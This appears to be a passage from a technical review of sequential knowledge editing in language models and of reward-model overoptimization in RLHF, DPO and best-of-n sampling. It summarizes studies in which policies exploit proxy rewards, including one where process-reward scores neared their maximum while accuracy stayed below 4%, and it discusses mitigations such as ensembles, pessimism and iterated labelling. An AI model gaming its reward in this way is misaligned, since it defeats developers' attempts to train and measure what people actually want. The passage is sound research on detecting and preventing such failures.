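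Anchoring also delayed the collapse. MEMIT collapsed after 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit, an editor that avoids changing the layer's output on recorded text, had collapsed after 4,000 edits without anchoring, but with it did not collapse during the 20,877-edit sequence. Single edits were still about as effective. But the full sequence still damaged similar facts, as these results for AlphaEdit with anchoring show.

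| Model | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, reworded question | Similar facts kept, before / after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 98% | 83% | 90% / 60% |
| Qwen 7B | 90% | 55% | 86% / 73% |
| GPT-J 6B | 99% | 91% | 84% / 61% |

Norm anchoring does not directly help with the negation problem. It changes the length of the value but keeps the direction the search found, and the edited layer still returns the same value after "is" and "is not".

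### Working from the original model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, break the same loop differently. They keep a copy of the original weights $W_0$ and use it to find every key $k_i$ and every planned change $r_i=v_i-W_0k_i$, so earlier edits can't inflate later ones. If $K_0$ contains keys from ordinary text, the total weight change after $j$ edits is

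$$\Delta W_j=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^\top+K_0K_0^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

up to constants that set the balance between new facts and old behaviour. Each edit only adds a term to the two sums, so the result is the same as if all the edits had arrived together. The equivalence is exact for a single layer but can fail when a change in one edited layer alters the keys of the next.

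They prove that the edited weights can grow at most linearly with the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, at most logarithmically if it protects them, and only up to a fixed limit with the new method. The proof assumes a fixed maximum for the planned changes, but in the feedback loop that maximum rises with the weights. The linear limit therefore doesn't contradict the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured.

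After 10,000 edits with this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave the new answer to 91% of the edited CounterFact questions, but to only 49% of the reworded ones. Its score on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. A popular alternative, trimming each weight change after calculating it, postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

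Editors that learn from gradients instead of solving for a stored value can also be stable. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that several of the most durable ones rescale their gradients using a running average and spread from all edits so far. Removing this step caused an immediate collapse. With it, an edit worked better when other edits had come before it, presumably because these statistics were more accurate by then.

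Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits, 100 at a time. UltraEdit and RLEdit, two of the same editors, did much worse when Liu, Zhu and colleagues made CounterFact edits one at a time. Llama then preferred the new answer in only 60% and 65% of cases, respectively. Rescaling may therefore work better when each step contains many edits.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts doesn't reliably make edits last either. In the same comparison, after Llama was fine-tuned on each fact in turn, the new answer was more likely than the old one on 69% of CounterFact questions, and the model produced the new answer on only 9% of ZsRE questions. This result doesn't rule out training that mixes new facts with old ones and negated questions, which could supply what a single-answer objective lacks.

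### How much of the planned change is stored

ROME stores the chosen value exactly, while MEMIT balances the new fact against disturbance to old ones. MEMIT's formula therefore works like damping and stores only part of the planned change. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, show that for a single edit this part is

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=k^\top(K_0K_0^\top+K_pK_p^\top)^{-1}k$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. A key unlike those in ordinary text and earlier edits has a large $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 9, the layer stores 90% of the change, but if it is 0.5, the layer stores only a third. Across 500 ZsRE edits, $\rho$ was about 49 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 5th.

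So the value that worked during the search may not be the one the network ends up using. MetaKE therefore calculates a trial weight change at each step of the search and evaluates the network as if the edit had already been made. The objective rewards the new answer and penalizes changes on unrelated prompts. To save time, MetaKE approximates the gradient using only the last edited layer. The approximate gradient pointed broadly the same way as the true one in 96 of 100 test edits.

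In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust the damping instead. They found that edits with a small $\rho$ often failed but did little damage to other facts, while edits with a large $\rho$ usually succeeded but did more damage. Their method, GEDIT, sets the penalty separately for each edit so that a similar share of the change is stored every time. For example, if the chosen level is 2, the share is two thirds.

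GEDIT also forbids changes in the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys. Adding this restriction to AlphaEdit raised the share of edited questions with the new answer from zero to 78% after 10,000 single edits to Llama. An answer counted only if the model ranked it first, so a broken model scores zero on this test instead of 50%.

### Rules for an edit

It helps to limit the size of the value as well as the weight change. For a long sequence of edits, it also helps to keep the original weights, calculate keys and values from them, and track the size of the edited matrix. A steady rise is a reason to go back to an earlier version, even if the latest edits still pass their own tests.

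The search for the value should include cases where the new answer would be wrong. For Darrieux, these would include her place of birth, the mother tongues of other French actresses, and the negated question. The answers about her birthplace and the other actresses should stay the same, so the objective can penalize any change in the model's predictions there. The answer to the negated question may have to change, because "French" is now a correct completion. For that question, the objective should penalize only the new answer, "English". These penalties are best calculated on the network with the trial edit in place, as MetaKE does for unrelated prompts. If no value satisfies all the cases, the subject's last token is probably the wrong place for the edit.

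A final test of the edit should use kinds of question that played no part in the search. If the objective included negated questions, the test could use true-or-false statements, or questions that require combining the new fact with another one. Asking the same kinds of question about facts the model learned in training helps separate damage done by the edit from weaknesses the model already had. The test should score the answers the model writes, and it should be repeated after later edits, since they can undo earlier ones.

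## Reward models: do more data and less optimization prevent the failure?

An edit to a network's weights usually targets one fact, but training on a reward model can change every response the network writes. If the network learns to write high-scoring responses that people dislike, developers can try to fix this by fitting the reward model to more comparisons or by stopping optimization sooner.

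### From comparisons to a policy

Each comparison records a prompt $x$, the response someone preferred, $y_w$, and the response they rejected, $y_l$. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the standard loss for fitting the reward model $r$, which follows from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\mathrm{mean}\;\log\Bigl(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}\Bigr)$$

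The loss on one comparison is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it.

Developers can then optimize the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *best-of-n* sampling, which doesn't change the weights, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

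For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the selected answers. The average of $\log u$ for those answers is $-1/n$, which gives

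$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

if no two answers tie. The divergence is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Sampling ten times as many answers adds about 2.3 once $n$ is large.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of what this optimization achieves. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of these pairs to fit proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. Because the gold model could score any response, they could measure the real gain at every stage.

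The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the original policy's average reward set to zero, these curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ means faster early gains, and a larger $\beta$ means the gains fade sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

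Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it predicted well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a steadily smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once gave none. A larger policy started better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's.

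When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At the same divergence, a policy trained with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

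A KL limit that is safe for best-of-n is also a poor guide to a safe limit for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same gain. Many changes to a policy affect neither the learned reward nor the true reward but still add to the divergence.

The falling curve helps to distinguish between the explanations. If errors are independent and normally distributed, luck can make $\alpha$ smaller but can't produce a decline, and real reward models show little sign of heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped improving them. If length merely accompanies quality because informative answers tend to be long, Gao and colleagues would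 expect smaller gains from the start, as with luck.

This division is an interpretation of two fitted constants, since the experiment didn't measure how far the responses were from the data or which features raised their scores. Another limitation is that the gold model shares its architecture with the proxies, so their scores may match its scores more closely than they would match people's judgments. The gold model also leaves out any errors that human labellers make about what they want.

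### Similar failures in other methods

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. It starts from the best possible policy under the usual KL penalty, where $\beta$ is now the strength of that penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the loss for comparisons, where the extra term cancels, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy's probabilities then serve as the reward model.

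Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original model. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

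The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a parabola in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The similar shape doesn't prove a shared cause, because DPO doesn't use a separate model to score the policy's new responses. The results do show that removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer does not guarantee success. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems using only these scores as the reward. The scores neared their maximum, while true accuracy stayed below 4%. The problems were probably too hard for a model of that size, so it was unlikely to earn high scores through correct solutions, but a reliable reward model would then have kept the scores low.

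### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) proposes one. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, which measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain is at most

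$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The budget part of the bound comes from a general inequality that limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This limit is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data part comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. This ceiling therefore grows with $M$ in the same way as the highest score among $2pM$ candidates.

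Take an overlap of 0.001, chosen only for illustration, and measure gains in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| Comparisons | Relevant responses | Largest useful KL budget | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 600 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 million | 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by 0.6 standard deviations. To use the larger budget, a developer would need to increase $n$ from about 1,600 to 16,000. The ceilings are also somewhat loose, because the best of 600 normal draws averages 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 6,000 averages 3.7. The same work proves that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve gains that grow at this rate, but the proof requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which takes at least 8 million comparisons when the overlap is 0.001.

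The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A separate language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers found the $n$ that gave the highest gold reward and examined how that peak depended on the number of comparisons.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt M$ explained 80%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. The first two are too close to tell apart for that proxy, and $\log M$ did slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted the peaks significantly better. Each curve was fitted to only ten points. The strongly diminishing returns are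 therefore much better established than the exact formula.

The good fit doesn't confirm the theory's explanation for diminishing returns. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but every test answer in the experiment was outside it, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing. There is also no way to look up the overlap $p$ for a real dataset.

The fitted law also describes only the peak gold reward, so we can't use it to predict whether the gold reward flattens or falls when the developer optimizes past the peak. The bound allows either, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward fell.

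### A fault in the top one percent

Whether best-of-n gets worse depends on a small part of the reward model's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the selected answer as

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average quality of answers at position $u$ in the ranking by score. With 64 samples, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the ranking almost half the time.

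Suppose answers in the bottom half of the ranking are right 40% of the time and those in the top half 60%, except for the top 1%, which are right only 20% of the time. This fault lowers average accuracy by 0.4 points, so it would barely show up in an ordinary test of the reward model. Here is the accuracy of best-of-n.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
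| Selected answer right | 50% | 54% | 57% | 54% | 41% | 23% |

After five samples, each extra sample makes the result worse on average. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ can get worse with more samples only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and that if $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ does too. A fault in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. They also show that even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than a random answer if the errors are largest for bad answers.

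This suggests checking *tail calibration*, meaning whether the highest-scoring answers are better than average. Gui and colleagues did so for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the eighth of the answers that the reward model ranked highest was better than average. All six exceptions were on a programming task. One of these reward models did best with two samples and lost 5.9 points of accuracy by 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as they had two answers to choose from, and with 32 samples their accuracy was 8 to 17 points lower than with a single random answer.

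They then used half of the prompts to decide whether and where to limit $n$, and measured the effect on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over always taking the best of 32. A softer rule, which favours high-ranked answers without always picking the top one, gained the same amount. Over all 65 combinations, the limit gained 0.9 points, because most of them needed no limit.

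The tail check predicted well where a limit would help (AUROC 0.98), but so did simple ranking accuracy over all answers (0.97). This seems to conflict with the results of Rafailov and colleagues, who found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately a policy's implied scores predicted people's preferences and how good its summaries were. But Gui and colleagues tested rankings of answers from the same pool that best-of-n would choose from, whereas Rafailov and colleagues tested recorded pairs that the trained policy had not written. The source of the test answers may matter more than whether the test covers the whole ranking or just the top.

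### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also change the scores that the optimizer sees. An ensemble of reward models helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. If each of $k$ reward models has an error variance of 1 and any two have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6 times that of a single model, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.5 times. A search can still exploit the errors the models share.

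Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among finished responses. Optimizing against one reward model often failed to improve the score from another fitted to the same data, so some errors are specific to each model. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because sometimes every member made a similar mistake.

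*Pessimism* lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, as conservative surrogates do for unfamiliar designs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-n. They train a small network $P$ on typical answers to predict $T$, the reward model's own activations at a middle layer. The prediction should be poor for answers unlike those, so they use its error as a penalty:

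$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

The training requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. The network was trained on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on new problems from that set and on two harder benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best value of $n$ and then at $n = 512$.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
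|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the harder benchmarks, the answers with the smallest penalty were right more often than those with the best combined score, so including the reward model's scores apparently made the selection worse.

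This success may come partly from avoiding badly formatted answers, since typical answers to these problems follow the required format. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that ignored the format highest, while the penalty favoured a short one that followed it. On a task where the best answers are unusual, the same penalty would lower their scores.

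Larger penalty networks predicted the reward model's activations more accurately but gave worse results, because they also predicted the activations for strange answers accurately. Predicting the output of a random network, as earlier work in reinforcement learning did, helped much less than predicting the reward model's activations.

### New comparisons as the policy moves

The remaining approach is to keep the reward model up to date. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this could achieve. Suppose the developer divides a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every time. Adding up the rounds gives

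$$k\cdot\frac dk\Bigl(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Bigr)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

Four rounds would therefore add $1.39\,\beta d$ to the gold reward. Half of that would come from the second round, and the third and fourth would add progressively less. The formula can't hold for very large $k$, since it would then imply unlimited gains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the labels and used reinforcement learning to train a 410-million-parameter policy against that proxy.

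In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the original policy. The best results came from fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold reward remained after the fourth.

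The improvement depends on which responses people compare, as well as how many. Pooling the comparisons gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, but when Wolf and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the fourth round was still much better than the first. We would expect this if the first reward model failed because the policy had moved away from that model's training data.

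The starting point for each round mattered too. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest policy, without pooling all the comparisons, the policy never recovered from early overoptimization, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using only the latest, although combining them worked better with larger reward models. All these models are very small by current standards, and the labels came from another model instead of people.

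New labels are expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without them. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's activations. After each training step, R2M adjusts a small part of the reward model using a comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Adding R2M to a standard algorithm raised the win rate on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. When the judging corrected for length, the gain was 2.9% to 6.1%, so longer responses may account for some of the improvement.

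The reward model supplies its own labels, so if it prefers the worse of two responses, the update strengthens the mistake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The reported gains suggest that this problem did not dominate in R2M's tests, but only labels from outside the loop could correct such a mistake.

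### Rules for a reward model

The main test of a reward model should use answers that the optimizer selects, as in the champion checks described earlier. For best-of-n, one set of labels can cover many values of $n$. If people grade 32 answers to each prompt, the developer can sort the answers by the reward model's score and calculate the expected grade of the highest-scoring answer for every $n$ up to 32. With $n=16$, for example, the top-ranked answer is selected half the time, because a random 16 of the 32 answers has an even chance of including it. The developer should do this separately for each kind of task, since a reward model that works for mathematics may fail for code. The results don't justify using more than 32 samples, because the reward model may have faults that appear only at higher scores.

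For reinforcement learning, developers can have people compare the original policy's responses with those of several versions saved during training. Training should stop when later versions no longer win more often than earlier ones, even if the proxy reward is still rising. The versions should come from the training method the developer plans to use, because a given KL divergence means different things for different methods.

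The KL budget should depend on how much data the reward model has. Developers can't calculate the budget from the theoretical bound, because nobody knows the overlap, but they can use the bound as a guide to adjusting a budget they have already found by testing. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, or roughly ten times as many samples. The developer should then test again at the new limit. With a small dataset, the best budget may be very low, and below a couple of thousand comparisons the reward model may not be worth optimizing against at all.

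When the budget runs out, the developer should next label responses from the current policy. The developer can add these labels to the earlier comparisons, fit a new reward model and restart from the original policy. This combination was the most reliable in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Keeping some of the new labels out of the fitting is worthwhile because the developer can use them to check early whether the new reward model misjudges the responses that the last one encouraged.
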